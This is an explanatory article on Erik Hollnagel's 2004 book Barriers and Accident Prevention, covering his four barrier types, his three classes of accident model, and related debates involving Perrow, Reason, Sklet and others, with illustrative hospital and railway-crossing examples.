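# Erik Hollnagel's Barriers and Accident Prevention (2004): its classifications of barriers and accident models

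## Accidents, causes and barriers before 2004

Erik Hollnagel's *Barriers and Accident Prevention* (2004) is about safety in industry, transport and health care. Hollnagel, a Danish psychologist, was then professor of human-machine interaction at Linköping University in Sweden. Readers know the book mainly for two classifications. One divides the barriers that people put between themselves and harm into physical, functional, symbolic and incorporeal systems. The other divides accident models, the sets of assumptions people use to explain accidents, into sequential, epidemiological and systemic types.

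Hollnagel came to the subject largely through nuclear power and computing. According to his publisher's biography, he worked at the Danish firm Computer Resources International from 1985 to 1993, then at the British company HRA Ltd, and from 1995 as principal advisor at the OECD Halden Reactor Project, an international nuclear research programme in Norway, until he took the Linköping chair in 1999. By then he had written two books on human reliability, the study of how and how often people fail at tasks.

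### What an accident is, and what a cause is

Hollnagel opens the book with a bus accident that happened while he was working on the introduction. On 28 May 2002 a double-decker came off the ferry from Travemünde at the Danish port of Gedser and drove into the low roof over a customs booth. Four people died and 18 went to hospital. Buses were supposed to use another lane, and the driver had missed three signs warning of the limited height.

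Hollnagel defines an accident as a short, sudden and unexpected event that results, directly or indirectly, from human activity and has an unwanted outcome. The definition therefore excludes earthquakes. It also excludes toxic waste that builds up over years, because the signs were there all along, and terrorist attacks, because somebody intends the outcome. Hollnagel uses the word only for the event, not for its cause or outcome. This distinction is useful in practice because it may still be possible to prevent the harm when nobody can prevent the event.

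A cause is an event or condition that an investigator judges to have brought about the accident. At Gedser, the obvious candidate is the driver's inattention. He may have been inattentive because he was following the cars in front, had slept too little, or had eaten a heavy meal on the ferry. Hollnagel uses these guesses to show how people usually reason after an accident. They work backwards one step at a time, and the procedure has no rule for where to stop.

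The low roof was a hazard, a standing source of possible harm. A barrier is something that can either prevent an event or protect against its consequences. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006), a survey of how different industries use the term, reports that Hollnagel classes barriers as prevention if they are meant to work before a specific initiating event and as protection if they are meant to work after it. Gedser had several preventive barriers, including lane markings, height signs and blinking warning lights triggered by a photocell, and all were in working order. After the accident the port removed the roof at once, which made a repeat impossible whatever the driver's state of mind had been. It could have done so earlier, since the booth was no longer in use.

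*Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, uses the term "accident model" for the whole body of axioms, beliefs and facts from which someone explains how accidents happen. Familiar examples are the domino model, in which each event triggers the next, and the Swiss cheese model, in which harm passes through holes in successive defences. A method is a step-by-step procedure for investigating an accident, so that two investigators working from the same model reach similar results.

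### Barriers, from energy to defence in depth

The modern idea of a safety barrier owes much to the energy model, which Sklet traces to James Gibson in 1961 and to William Haddon, who developed it and in 1980 presented ten strategies for preventing accidents. The model has three parts: a hazard, which is a source of energy; a victim, which is any vulnerable target; and a barrier that keeps them apart. A guard over a saw blade is one such barrier, and its appeal is that it works the same way whether the operator slipped, fell asleep or was badly trained.

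The energy model fits some safety measures better than others. A height sign works only if a driver reads it and acts on it; it doesn't physically block a bus from hitting a roof or absorb any energy. Users of the model soon extended it to cover such measures. In the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, an investigation method that Sklet cites from 1980, barriers include procedures as well as physical measures, as long as they channel energy or control its release.

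Nuclear engineers pushed the idea further with defence in depth, the principle that a plant should have several independent barriers, so that one can fail without an accident following. Harms-Ringdahl (1999), in *Beskrivningar och modeller av säkerhetsfunktioner* ("Descriptions and models of safety functions"), sets out the usual five levels:

1. Prevent disturbances and faults in operation.
2. Control the disturbances that happen anyway, and detect faults.
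3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. Control and limit severe accidents beyond that.
5. Reduce the consequences if radioactive material escapes.

Each level is there in case the one above it fails. The physical barriers in an operating reactor are normally the fuel, its cladding, the pressure-bearing primary system and the containment.

Harms-Ringdahl also reports that Nordic engineers aimed for core damage at most once in 100,000 reactor-years, with at most one such case in ten leading to a release. Together, these targets allow one release per million reactor-years. Combining barriers can produce probabilities this low, but the calculation depends on whether the barriers fail independently. If they do, three barriers that each fail once in a hundred demands will all fail together once in a million. If all three depend on the same power supply, they could fail together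 far more often. The engineers therefore insisted on separation (keeping safety systems physically and functionally apart) and diversity (building them on different principles).

By the late 1990s, the word "barrier" was being used for much more than physical structures. Swedish nuclear regulations of 1998 still defined a barrier as a physical enclosure of radioactive material, but other Nordic work reviewed by Harms-Ringdahl also included technical and administrative barriers. In a passage that Sklet quotes from the 2004 book, Hollnagel contrasts the mostly physical barriers of a medieval castle with modern defence in depth, which also includes event reporting and safety policies. Researchers were also studying barrier failure itself. Busby and Hughes (2003), in *Effects that defeat risk reducing measures*, examined fifty reported oil-drilling accidents to find out which barriers had been,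 or should have been, in place and what had undermined them.

The term "barrier" can cover both a containment vessel and a policy document, and the psychologist Ola Svenson did much to organise it. Svenson (1991), *The Accident Evolution and Barrier Function (AEB) Model Applied to Incident Analysis*, presented a model that gave equal weight to technical systems and to people and organisations, and applied it to an incident in the Swedish nuclear industry. Svenson's distinction between barrier functions and barrier systems lasted. A barrier function is to stop an accident from developing, so that the next event in the chain never happens, and a barrier system is whatever performs that function. The manual, Svenson (2000), *Accident Analysis and Barrier Function (AEB) Method*, gives the example of a robot that must not move into a prohibited area. Blocking the robot is the function, and either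 an operator or a computer can perform it. One operator can also perform several functions. An analyst who keeps function and system separate can first ask what needs stopping, and then what would stop it most reliably or cheaply.

In Svenson's method, a human factors specialist and a specialist in the technical system draw the accident as a chain of errors in two columns, one human and one technical. For each pair of successive errors, they ask which barrier function could have broken the chain between them, and whether it was missing or ineffective. Svenson concludes that looking for a root cause is "meaningless", because removing any one of the errors would have prevented the accident.

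But the diagram is still a chain, because each box may have only one arrow in and one arrow out. Svenson concedes that this is an approximation for systems in which many things happen at once.

### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow made the strongest case against treating accidents as chains of events. He published the book after studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. *Accidents, Normal*, his later encyclopedia entry, bases the theory on two properties of a system.

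The first property is how its parts interact, which ranges from linear to complex. An assembly line is linear because a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a failure near the end. A chemical plant is complex because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, and problems can spread through connections that operators are not thinking about. Operators of complex systems also have to infer what is happening indirectly, from instruments.

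Coupling, the other property, runs from loose to tight. A loosely coupled system has slack, so work can wait, steps can change order, and people can find substitutes. In a tightly coupled system, the sequence is fixed, delay is impossible, and the only buffers are those the designers built in.

Complexity and coupling vary independently. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, so a failure is easy to understand but may be impossible to contain. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so unexpected problems are common but people can work around them, for example by finding another lecturer. Nuclear plants are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow argues that in such a complex system, two or more small failures will sooner or later interact in a way that no designer anticipated, getting past the safeguards and baffling the operators. Because the system is also tightly coupled, the failures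 spread before anyone has worked out what is going on. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it arises from the system's make-up, even though it may be very rare.

Perrow's model case is Three Mile Island, where he counts four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have dealt with any one failure, but the four together produced readings that were correct yet misleading. The operators made things worse by following their training, and more than half the core melted.

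Perrow's theory covers a small class of events, though some of them have catastrophic potential. He says that accidents of this type are far rarer than accidents in which a component simply fails. He also says that Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* space shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not of this type, because in each case people made large and avoidable mistakes.

It also makes trouble for anyone who puts their faith in barriers. Perrow (1999), in the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, argues that extra warnings and safeguards add to a system's complexity and may create new kinds of accident. His remedy for the most dangerous systems is to abandon them, scale them back or redesign them. Hollnagel does not go that far. He holds that accidents are not inevitable and that people can prevent many, perhaps most, of them. James Reason, the psychologist behind the Swiss cheese model,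 picked out this difference in his endorsement of the book, where he wrote that Hollnagel, unlike Perrow, "offers a viable way forward". (An endorsement is not a review, of course.)

### The case against looking for the cause

Hollnagel set out his doubts about causes before the book appeared, in the chapter "Barrier analysis and accident prevention". The chapter first appeared in November 2003, in the hardback of *Innovation and Consolidation in Aviation* (Edkins and Pfister, 2003), a volume of papers from an aviation psychology symposium held in Sydney in 2000. The 2017 e-book is a reissue.

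Investigators usually say they want the set of causes that is necessary and sufficient to explain what happened, but Hollnagel argues that in many cases the cause they name reflects what the parties have at stake as much as it reflects the event. He quotes a 1986 passage by Perrow on why operators so often get the blame. If the design was at fault, the owners face shutdowns and expensive refitting. If management was at fault, the people in charge are in danger. If an operator was at fault, everything can stay as it is, with some added training. In an encyclopedia entry, Perrow applies this to Three Mile Island, where operators were blamed for cutting back the high-pressure injection of water, as they had learned to do. He allows that a thorough investigation occasionally moves the blame upwards, so he is describing a tendency, and the entry supports it with cases but doesn't count how often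 it occurs.

Even an impartial investigator who is looking for *the* cause tends to neglect the other conditions that contributed. Hollnagel says a proper analysis should also cover the general state of the system at the time and, in particular, the barriers that may have failed. Perrow describes a related mistake. Investigators find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them without checking the plants that had A and B but no accident, so they can miss a third condition that made the difference.

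In the book's first chapter, Hollnagel argues that engineers have become good at guarding against single failures, so the accidents that remain mostly need two or more things to go wrong together, and there are too many combinations to deal with one at a time. A system with 1,000 possible single failures has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million possible triples. Hollnagel thinks that trying to prevent such accidents by eliminating individual causes is usually futile. A barrier is more efficient because it can work without anyone knowing the precise cause. For example, a sprinkler puts out a fire however the fire began.

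This seems right for sprinklers. Gedser is a harder case, because four people died there even though every barrier was working. Nobody needs to know why a driver is inattentive to take down a roof, but anyone choosing between a bigger sign and a steel bar across the lane needs some idea of why drivers miss signs.

### Models ahead of methods

According to the publisher's description of the book, researchers had come to explain accidents by complex interactions since the mid-1980s, but the methods available to practitioners had not made the same progress. Hollnagel's work in aviation, power production, road traffic and health care had convinced him that people in those fields needed something they could use.

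Hollnagel and Speziali later wrote that most of the methods still used to assess risk and investigate accidents go back to the 1960s. Engineers devised fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could produce it, in 1961 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Methods that dealt with human error followed Three Mile Island, and concern with organisations followed Chernobyl in 1986. Hollnagel and Speziali estimate that methods lag behind the systems they are meant for by 20 years or more, because investigators tend to replace a method only when it has plainly failed to explain something.

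Dekker, another Linköping researcher, argued in *Why we need new accident models* that existing models, with their mechanical metaphors, were a poor fit for recent accidents in very safe systems, where an organisation may drift into failure gradually. Hollnagel set out to supply a new accident model and an accompanying method for barrier analysis and prevention.

In his subtitle, Hollnagel promises greater safety "by understanding the nature of accidents rather than finding their causes". This rejects the search for causes more firmly than his argument does, since the 2003 chapter still called for investigators to look for specific causes, among other things. The larger change is in how to prevent accidents. According to the publisher, Hollnagel proposed combining barrier functions with performance monitoring (watching how a system is actually running) instead of eliminating or containing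 causes one by one.

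## The 2004 book's three types of accident model

Investigators seldom state which accident model they are using, and many have probably never thought about it. But according to the publisher's description of *Barriers and Accident Prevention*, Hollnagel argues that the model "largely determines how the analysis is done and what can be achieved". He compares three types of model. An invented accident helps to show how they differ.

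A hospital patient is due 5 units of insulin on a Saturday. The doctor has written "5U" by hand. The nurse reads the U as a zero and injects 50 units. Ward rules require a second nurse to check every insulin dose beforehand, but the only other nurse on duty is busy with a new admission and signs the chart afterwards. The pharmacist who reviews prescriptions doesn't work weekends. The patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low, but a nurse finds him in time and he recovers.

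### Sequential models

In a sequential model, an accident is the last event in a chain of causes and effects. The best-known version is the row of dominoes in *Industrial Accident Prevention*, by the early accident theorist H. W. Heinrich, first published in 1931. The five dominoes are social environment and ancestry, the fault of a person, an unsafe act together with a mechanical or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. They stand so close together that if the first one falls, it knocks down all the others. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023) quotes the domino passage from the second edition of 1941.

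An investigator using this model works backwards along the chain of events to a root cause, and the remedy is to remove a link. Heinrich advised engineers to focus on the unsafe act or hazard just before the accident and the immediate reasons for it.

In the hospital, the chain runs from the handwritten "U" to the misreading, the injection and the collapse in blood sugar. The investigator recommends retraining the nurse and banning the abbreviation. The ban is a good idea because it costs almost nothing and keeps every nurse in the building from giving a tenfold overdose in this particular way.

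Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, a survey for the Australian defence department, finds that sequential models work well for component failures and human errors in fairly simple systems, but less well when an accident requires several conditions to coincide. Qureshi also repeats an older complaint of Hollnagel's, that analysts using these models treated "human error" as a garbage can for whatever they couldn't trace to a technical failure. In the hospital case, a chain that ends with the nurse's misreading leaves out the missing check and the missing pharmacist.

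Heinrich's view of accidents was less rigid than his domino model. As Hopkins points out, Heinrich admitted that a person with faults may not act unsafely, that an unsafe act may not cause an accident, and that an accident may not injure anyone. Hopkins calls the domino model a "thought bubble" that Heinrich hardly used again.

### Epidemiological models

The second type takes its name from the study of disease. In these models, an accident, like an illness, results from several factors that happen to come together, some visible and some hidden. Hollnagel's main example is James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Each slice is a barrier, each hole is a weakness, and harm gets through when the holes line up. *Swiss Cheese Model*, an entry on the US patient-safety website AHRQ PSNet, applies this to surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices might include marking the correct site when the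 surgeon first meets the patient and checking the mark against the records in the operating room.

Some holes are active failures, which are unsafe acts by people working directly with the system. Others are latent conditions, which may have gone unnoticed for years. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzée and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the model, traces latent conditions to Reason's metaphor of "resident pathogens", which he drew from his two years as a medical student. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew the slices as overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub in 1987, and Reason added the holes. The drawing extended the nuclear engineers' idea of defence in depth to managers and their decisions. Rob Lee, an Australian air safety investigator, suggested the cheese image a few years later, and Reason used it in a simplified version of the model for doctors in 2000.

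Reason thought safety managers should concentrate on latent conditions because managers can find these before an accident, whereas active errors are hard to predict. He also thought that people higher in an organisation can create more latent conditions. The remedy is therefore to look for weaknesses in advance, at senior levels, and to strengthen the defences.

A second hospital investigator, working this way, treats the misreading as the active failure and asks why nothing stopped it. The latent conditions include low weekend staffing, the lack of a weekend pharmacist, and a habit, which managers had tolerated, of signing for checks afterwards. The investigator recommends weekend pharmacy cover, enough staff for a real second check, and prescribing software that rejects a 50-unit dose for this patient.

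These recommendations are better than the first set, but the model gives little help in finding them. Anything can be a hole, and critics cited by Larouzée and Le Coze complain that the drawing doesn't show how to apply slices and holes to a real workplace. Even regular users disagree about what the drawing means. In a 2005 survey by Thomas Perneger of health professionals who regularly used the model, only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and few chose adding a barrier as a way to improve safety.

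The search for latent conditions also has no natural end. The second investigator could go on from the staffing to the hospital's budget and then to the health ministry, but each step would help the ward less. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards causes remote from the accident in time and place.

Hollnagel himself objects that an epidemiological model still combines causes in a linear way. It includes more lines of causation, but the investigator still traces each one from cause to effect, and prevention still means improving defences.

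### Systemic models

In a systemic model, an accident emerges from the way a whole system works. Qureshi, drawing on Hollnagel's book, says that these models describe the characteristic performance of the system as a whole rather than specific mechanisms of cause and effect. The source of accidents is performance variability, the ordinary differences in how people, machines and organisations work from day to day. People constantly adjust their work to the time and information they have, and usually this is why the work gets done. Occasionally several adjustments combine to produce an accident, although none of them would count as a failure on its own.

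So a third investigator starts by asking how the ward gives insulin on an evening when nothing goes wrong. Suppose doctors nearly always write "U", and nurses notice odd doses because they know their patients. Second signatures often come late, because waiting for a colleague would delay everyone's injection past supper. It is usually safe for the second nurse to sign late because the first knows the patients, and for the first to hurry because a colleague will usually look in.

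On that Saturday, supper came early, the new admission kept the colleague away, and the patient had moved from another ward that afternoon, so the nurse didn't know his usual dose. Each shortcut had depended on the others to be safe, and all of them became unsafe at the same time.

The remedy is to monitor this variability and damp it before it builds up. The ward could track how many injections are due before a meal and how many of the patients are new, and borrow a nurse or delay supper when both numbers are high. Barriers are still useful alongside monitoring, so the dose limit in the prescribing software would stay.

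The drawback is that someone has to watch ordinary work, which takes longer than reading an incident report. An instruction to "keep an eye on busy evenings" is also harder to enforce than a ban on an abbreviation. The third investigator could also mistake a coincidence for a cause. Almost any evening looks unusual in some respect when examined closely enough, so the investigator should check whether supper also came early on evenings when nobody got the wrong dose.

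### "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find"

Hollnagel later summed up how the model affects the investigation as "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". The three investigators at the hospital examined the same overdose, but one found a misread letter, another found weak defences, and the third found a set of shortcuts that depended on one another. None of these findings is false, and each investigator recommended a remedy based on their own finding.

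Something similar may have happened on a larger scale. In the 1960s, investigators attributed most accidents to technology and equipment. By the mid-1990s, human performance was by far the most common explanation, and organisational causes were slowly becoming more common. Some of the change is probably real, since equipment became more reliable. But people can hardly have become that much more careless in thirty years, so some of it must reflect what investigators had learned to look for.

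The maxim has limits, because any competent investigator would have found that the patient received 50 units, whatever accident model they had in mind. The model matters more when the investigator decides which of the many facts about that evening are worth collecting, and where to stop.

If all three accounts can be true, it makes more sense to ask which is the most useful. *Accident Causation Models*, which assesses the three types using the philosophy of science, judges a model's usefulness by how many relevant what-if questions it lets people answer. In the hospital case, people can use the chain to work out what would have happened if the doctor had written "units" in full. The slices also let them work out what would have happened with a pharmacist on duty, and the systemic account adds what would have happened if supper had been late. By this standard the systemic model is the most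 useful here, although a ward with only an afternoon for the analysis might reasonably choose a model that answers fewer questions.

### How the scheme spread

Hollnagel had already used the three types in papers from the early 2000s, and the book made them widely known. Sequential models are also called "simple linear", epidemiological models "complex linear", and systemic models "non-linear". "Linear" here means that causes lead to effects in a definite order, so an investigator can trace them back one at a time. In a non-linear system, effects can feed back on their causes, and small changes can have very large results.

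Sidney Dekker's *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* (2006) presented the three types to working investigators and renamed the first the "sequence-of-events" model. Safety textbooks also took up the classification. For example, OHS Body of Knowledge's *Models of Causation* (2012), a chapter for Australian safety professionals, organizes its history of accident models under headings such as "simple sequential linear" and "complex linear". According to OSHwiki, the online encyclopedia of the European workplace safety agency, investigators' models typically fall into the same three groups.

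The classification later became an account of progress in accident modelling. Qureshi dates the domino model to the 1940s and epidemiological models to the 1980s, then presents systemic models as the answer to the failings of both. Larouzée and Le Coze object to ranking models in this way. They would rather compare strengths and weaknesses along several dimensions than assume that a more complex model is better.

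### Is Swiss cheese a systemic model?

The argument over the scheme has mostly been about the middle type, where Hollnagel put the Swiss cheese model. Reason still praised the book in his endorsement. Two years later, Reason, Hollnagel and Jean Pariès wrote a note called *Revisiting the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents* for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. In a passage that Larouzée and Le Coze quote as Reason's own view, the note calls the model "irrefutable by standard scientific methods", because no crucial experiment could lead anyone to reject it. The note adds that nobody ever meant the model to be a scientific model of that kind.

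This is a large concession, but it doesn't settle which class the model belongs to. Reason answered in 2008, "I still think of it as a systemic model". He added that there is no single right view of accidents and that practical usefulness matters more.

Larouzée and Le Coze defend Reason's model against its critics. They argue that it covers the whole system, including senior managers, and shows their influence more clearly than rival models do. They also say that the critics have looked only at the simplified drawing from 2000. A version from 1995 had double-headed arrows for feedback and described an accident as a loss of control over risks. By 1993, Reason had added a path from management decisions directly to weakened barriers, after studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which no unsafe act by the crew played a part.

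Much of this disagreement is about the word "systemic". Larouzée and Le Coze call a model systemic if it takes in the whole organisation, while Hollnagel also requires it to show parts of the system changing one another's behaviour. Larouzée and Le Coze accept that the difference is real, since they contrast Reason's loosely connected pathogens with self-adjusting behaviour that combines into unexpected patterns. On Hollnagel's definition, the famous drawing does seem to belong in the middle of his three types, because the holes in one slice don't affect the holes in the next. The 1995 version is harder to place, but Reason soon dropped it.

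Hopkins defends Reason against two other critics. One is Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, who wrote that Reason had "reinvented the domino model" with slices of cheese. Hopkins replies that a falling domino is enough to knock over the next one, whereas a hole in one slice does not affect the slice behind it. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident, but none is enough to cause it alone. Hopkins also rejects Leveson's claims that Reason assumes a single root cause, overemphasises human error and ignores decisions made years earlier. The last claim is especially odd, since latent conditions, which include such decisions, are central to the model.

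Dekker, the other critic, treats the Swiss cheese model as a product of a worldview inherited from Newton and Descartes. He argues that looking back for causes is of doubtful value because the past doesn't fully determine the future. Hopkins answers that preventing accidents doesn't require predicting them. In his view, investigators only need to find conditions that would have prevented the accident if they had been different, and then change them.

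Hopkins's argument about the dominoes is convincing, but it does little to weaken Hollnagel's classification, which already put the domino and Swiss cheese models in separate classes. If anything, the distinction between sufficient and necessary causes is a good reason to keep them apart.

Leveson had restated the opposite view before Hopkins wrote. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) lists the domino model, Swiss cheese, Hollnagel's own resonance model and the FRAM method under linear chains of events. Other writers have tried to repair the Swiss cheese model. *Hot cheese* presents a "processed" version of it. The paper acknowledges the criticism that Reason's version is simple and static, but notes that its use has been growing because the metaphor is so clear.

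Larouzée and Le Coze also discuss the critics' motives, though these don't determine whether a criticism is correct. They write that researchers make their names by criticising famous models and that consultants profit from replacing them, but they acknowledge that Reason and Wreathall also ran a consulting firm.

### Sorting other models

Other methods have also been put in more than one class. AcciMap, developed by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, maps the causes of an accident in layers, from government down to the physical events. Qureshi classifies Rasmussen's framework as systemic, but Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues (2024), in *Squeezing the Lemon*, credit Hollnagel with the three families and classify AcciMap as epidemiological.

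Wienen and colleagues' own case shows that the line between the types can blur. In 2018, a power cut of less than a minute hit a telecoms company while its backup links were out of service for maintenance. The network became congested and dropped messages from connected devices such as water-level sensors. The devices kept resending them, which made the congestion worse, and the company took sixteen hours to fully restore service. To show this feedback loop in AcciMap, Wienen and colleagues had to add a symbol for it, although they say such loops distinguish systemic models. The types may work better as descriptions of how an investigator reasons about a particular accident than as permanent labels for methods.

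The same Dutch group had earlier tried to classify the field's methods in *Learning from Accidents* (Wienen, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2018), a systematic literature review for a project started by the Dutch telecoms regulator. They collected methods published since the early 1970s in many industries, and asked what the state of the art was, whether they could derive a generic method from it, and how to choose a model for a given incident. They found that each class balances speed and benefit differently. They produced generic models for the sequential and epidemiological classes but not for the systemic one.

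According to the review, the number of proposed methods has risen steeply since the late 1990s, and quite a few have little published evidence of being used more than once or twice. Companies may use a method for years without publishing anything about it, so a lack of publications doesn't show that a method fails. But it often leaves an investigator choosing between the three types to rely mainly on the arguments of the people who devised the methods.

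## The 2004 book's four types of barrier

Hollnagel classifies barriers by their nature, which in practice means how they work and what they require of the person facing them. Sklet's summary of the book lists four types: physical (or material), functional, symbolic and incorporeal. They could all be used at a hypothetical level crossing where a minor road crosses a single-track railway, trains pass at 120 km/h, and cars must be kept off the track when a train comes.

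### From a steel gate to a rule

A physical barrier, such as a wall or a railing, blocks an action or event by being in the way. At the crossing, this could be a pair of steel gates heavy enough to stop a car. Once shut, they work even if the driver is drunk, asleep or unable to read. They can still fail structurally. Yang and Haugen (2014), in *A Fresh Look at Barriers from Alternative Perspectives on Risk*, apply Hollnagel's four types to the offshore oil industry and list ageing, poor design, faulty installation and loads beyond the design limits as the usual causes of such failures.

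A functional barrier sets a condition that a person or system must meet before the next action is possible. At the crossing, an interlock keeps the train's signal red until the gates have locked shut across the road. The condition can also be a delay, such as keeping the gates locked for ten seconds after the train has gone. An interlock works even if nobody understands it, so the signal will stay red if a signaller forgets about the gates and presses the button.

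But a functional barrier has to detect something, decide what to do and then do it, and it can fail at any of these steps. Yang and Haugen add that it becomes unreliable when people carry out the steps. Their example of a barrier falling short of its required performance is the blowout preventer, a set of valves that seals an oil well in an emergency. A Norwegian industry guideline requires it to fail no more than once in 100 demands, but in 11 cases where crews on deep-water rigs pressed the button to activate it, the well came under control in only six. The sample is small and may not be typical, but a device that met the requirement would be very unlikely to fail that often by chance.

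A symbolic barrier works only if somebody perceives it, interprets it and responds. The crossing's flashing red lights and bell are symbolic barriers, as were the height signs that the bus driver missed at Gedser. A red light marks a limit that a driver can ignore, whereas an interlock makes the next action impossible until its condition is met.

In *Countermeasures and Barriers*, Petersen (2005) uses the philosopher Charles Morris's theory of signs to distinguish signs that describe a situation, signs that change what people prefer, and signs that prescribe an action. At the crossing, examples would be a display counting down to the next train, a notice about the fine for crossing on red, and a stop sign. The countdown leaves drivers to work out what to do, and some will decide that 20 seconds is enough time to cross.

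An incorporeal barrier depends on what people know and is not present in the situation itself. Typical examples are rules and guidelines. Drivers learn before their test that they must not enter a crossing until there is space for the car on the far side. If nothing at the crossing shows this rule, a driver who never learned it has no such barrier. Hollnagel earlier called this type "immaterial", and some writers still use that name.

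### Hard cases

Many real crossings have a light boom instead of a steel gate. A car can snap the boom, so it is a weak physical barrier. It stops nearly all cars because drivers take it as an order to stop, which makes it largely symbolic. If the train's signal also stays red until the boom is down, the boom is part of a functional barrier too. The boom can be weak by design so that a driver caught between two booms can break out, whereas steel gates would trap the car in front of the train.

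Written procedures are also hard to classify. Sklet reports that the 2004 book treats rules as incorporeal, but Petersen, working from a 1999 paper, says that Hollnagel regards a procedure as symbolic because it prescribes what to do. The classification seems to depend on whether the person has the text in front of them at the time. For example, if the railway puts up a board with the rule about leaving space, drivers who never learned the rule can read it.

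So the types describe how barriers work, and one object can work in more than one way. This makes them more useful for comparing remedies than for labelling equipment. Rosness, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Feiltoleranse, barrierer og sårbarhet* ("Fault tolerance, barriers and vulnerability"), describe such a choice on Norwegian oil platforms. Companies had connected new gas-filled pipelines to platforms whose flare systems, which burn off excess gas, were too small for the extra flow. After a shutdown, gas at high pressure could build up behind the platform's inlet valves. Operators then had to open the valves in the right order, opening the throttling valve on each line last and gradually. Any other order could over-pressurise the equipment and, at worst, cause a leak.

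A bigger flare system was the obvious solution but was often too expensive or impractical. The alternatives were a detailed procedure, an interlock to stop operators from opening the wrong valve, or several pipes, each too narrow to let through a dangerous amount of gas. In Hollnagel's terms, the procedure is incorporeal or symbolic, the interlock is functional and the narrow pipes are physical. With narrow pipes, operators don't have to get the order right at every restart to avoid a disaster, as they do with the procedure.

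### Before or after which event?

Hollnagel also divides barriers into preventive ones, which act before an initiating event, and protective ones, which act after it. A barrier that only slows the development of an accident still counts as preventive. The distinction is still common. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider and its underground experiments, uses much the same one, with "mitigative" in place of "protective".

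But the classification depends on which event the analyst treats as the initiating event. Sklet's example is a system that shuts down an oil process when the pressure in the equipment gets too high. The shutdown is preventive if the initiating event is a release of oil or gas, because it works before anything leaks, but protective if the initiating event is the overpressure, because the pressure has already risen.

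The train's emergency brake has the same ambiguity. It is a protective barrier if the initiating event is a car stopping on the track, and a preventive one if the event is the collision. Two analysts who choose different events could therefore count different numbers of preventive barriers at the same crossing without either being wrong, so a count such as "four preventive barriers" means little without the event it is based on.

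Several engineering standards instead use three classes: prevention, control (keeping an event from escalating) and mitigation (reducing its effects). Hollnagel's protection covers both control and mitigation. Sklet also points out that some measures in place before a release, such as restrictions on welding near gas equipment, make the gas less likely to ignite but do not stop the release. Under Hollnagel's distinction, which is based on timing, these measures are preventive, although they prevent escalation.

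The book also distinguishes permanent barriers from temporary ones. Permanent barriers are usually part of the original design, but people may add them later, such as after an accident. Temporary barriers are restrictions that apply for a limited time, typically because external conditions have changed. For example, the railway might limit trains to 20 km/h while workers resurface the road at the crossing.

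Temporary barriers can confuse people who are used to the permanent ones. Busby and Hughes describe a drilling accident in which a temporary cover was there to stop people from falling through an opening. An operator mistook it for an extra layer on top of the usual protection and fell through the opening after the cover was removed.

### What makes a barrier good

The 2004 book contains a table of requirements for barrier quality, adapted from a 1988 Danish work on weapon safety. The requirements come under four headings:

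- **Adequacy:** the barrier can prevent every accident that the designers planned for.
- **Availability and reliability:** active barriers fail safely and undergo regular tests, and passive ones undergo routine inspection.
- **Robustness:** the barrier can withstand extreme events such as fire and flooding, and no single cause can disable two barriers.
- **Specificity:** using the barrier doesn't cause another accident or destroy what it protects.

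The steel gates do badly on specificity because they can trap a car on the track.

Hollnagel had published a longer and more practical list in 1995, which Sklet also summarises. It includes cost, delay and dependence on people, which matter when choosing between barriers. The table below applies the list to the steel gates, a physical barrier, and the rule about leaving space, an incorporeal one.

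| Criterion | Steel gates | Rule about leaving space |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: how well the barrier achieves its purpose | Stop any car from entering, but do nothing about one already on the track | Would keep queues off the track if everyone obeyed |
| Resources needed to introduce and maintain it | High | Low |
| Robustness: how well it withstands varying conditions | Good, though ice may jam the hinges | Poor when drivers are hurried or distracted |
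| Delay in implementation | Perhaps years | Short to write, but long before all drivers know it |
| Applicability to safety-critical tasks | Limited, since the regulator may object to trapping cars | Wide, since it needs no equipment |
| Availability when needed | Good if the closing mechanism works | Only if the driver remembers it |
| Ease of evaluation | Easy, by inspection and testing | Hard, because someone has to watch drivers |
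| Dependence on people | Low, apart from maintenance | Complete |

The rule is cheap and quick to introduce, but the gates are better in nearly every way that matters once a train is coming. A manager can introduce a rule the week after an accident, before there is money for gates, which may be one reason organisations collect so many rules. It probably makes sense to use both here, because the rule deals with queues that the gates can't prevent.

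### Sklet's alternative

Sklet proposed a different classification in 2006, when the Norwegian petroleum regulator required companies to know what barriers they had but had never clearly defined the word. Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers Involved in the Safety Management Systems*, reviewed 113 articles on safety barriers and found that Sklet's was the most cited, with 190 citations.

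Sklet first divides barriers into passive and active. A passive barrier doesn't have to act when something goes wrong. It may be physical, like a firewall, or human, like keeping a safe distance. An active barrier must respond to a change or a signal. It may be technical, like an automatic shutdown, or human, like a colleague's check of finished work, and many combine the two.

The two schemes bring out different weaknesses at the crossing. Hollnagel classes both the fence beside the track and the steel gates as physical. Sklet classes the fence as passive but the gates as active, because something has to close them before each train, and this difference is important to the engineer who maintains the motors. A fixed warning sign has no obvious place in Sklet's scheme, because it is a passive object that works only if a driver actively responds. Hollnagel's symbolic type describes it much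 better.

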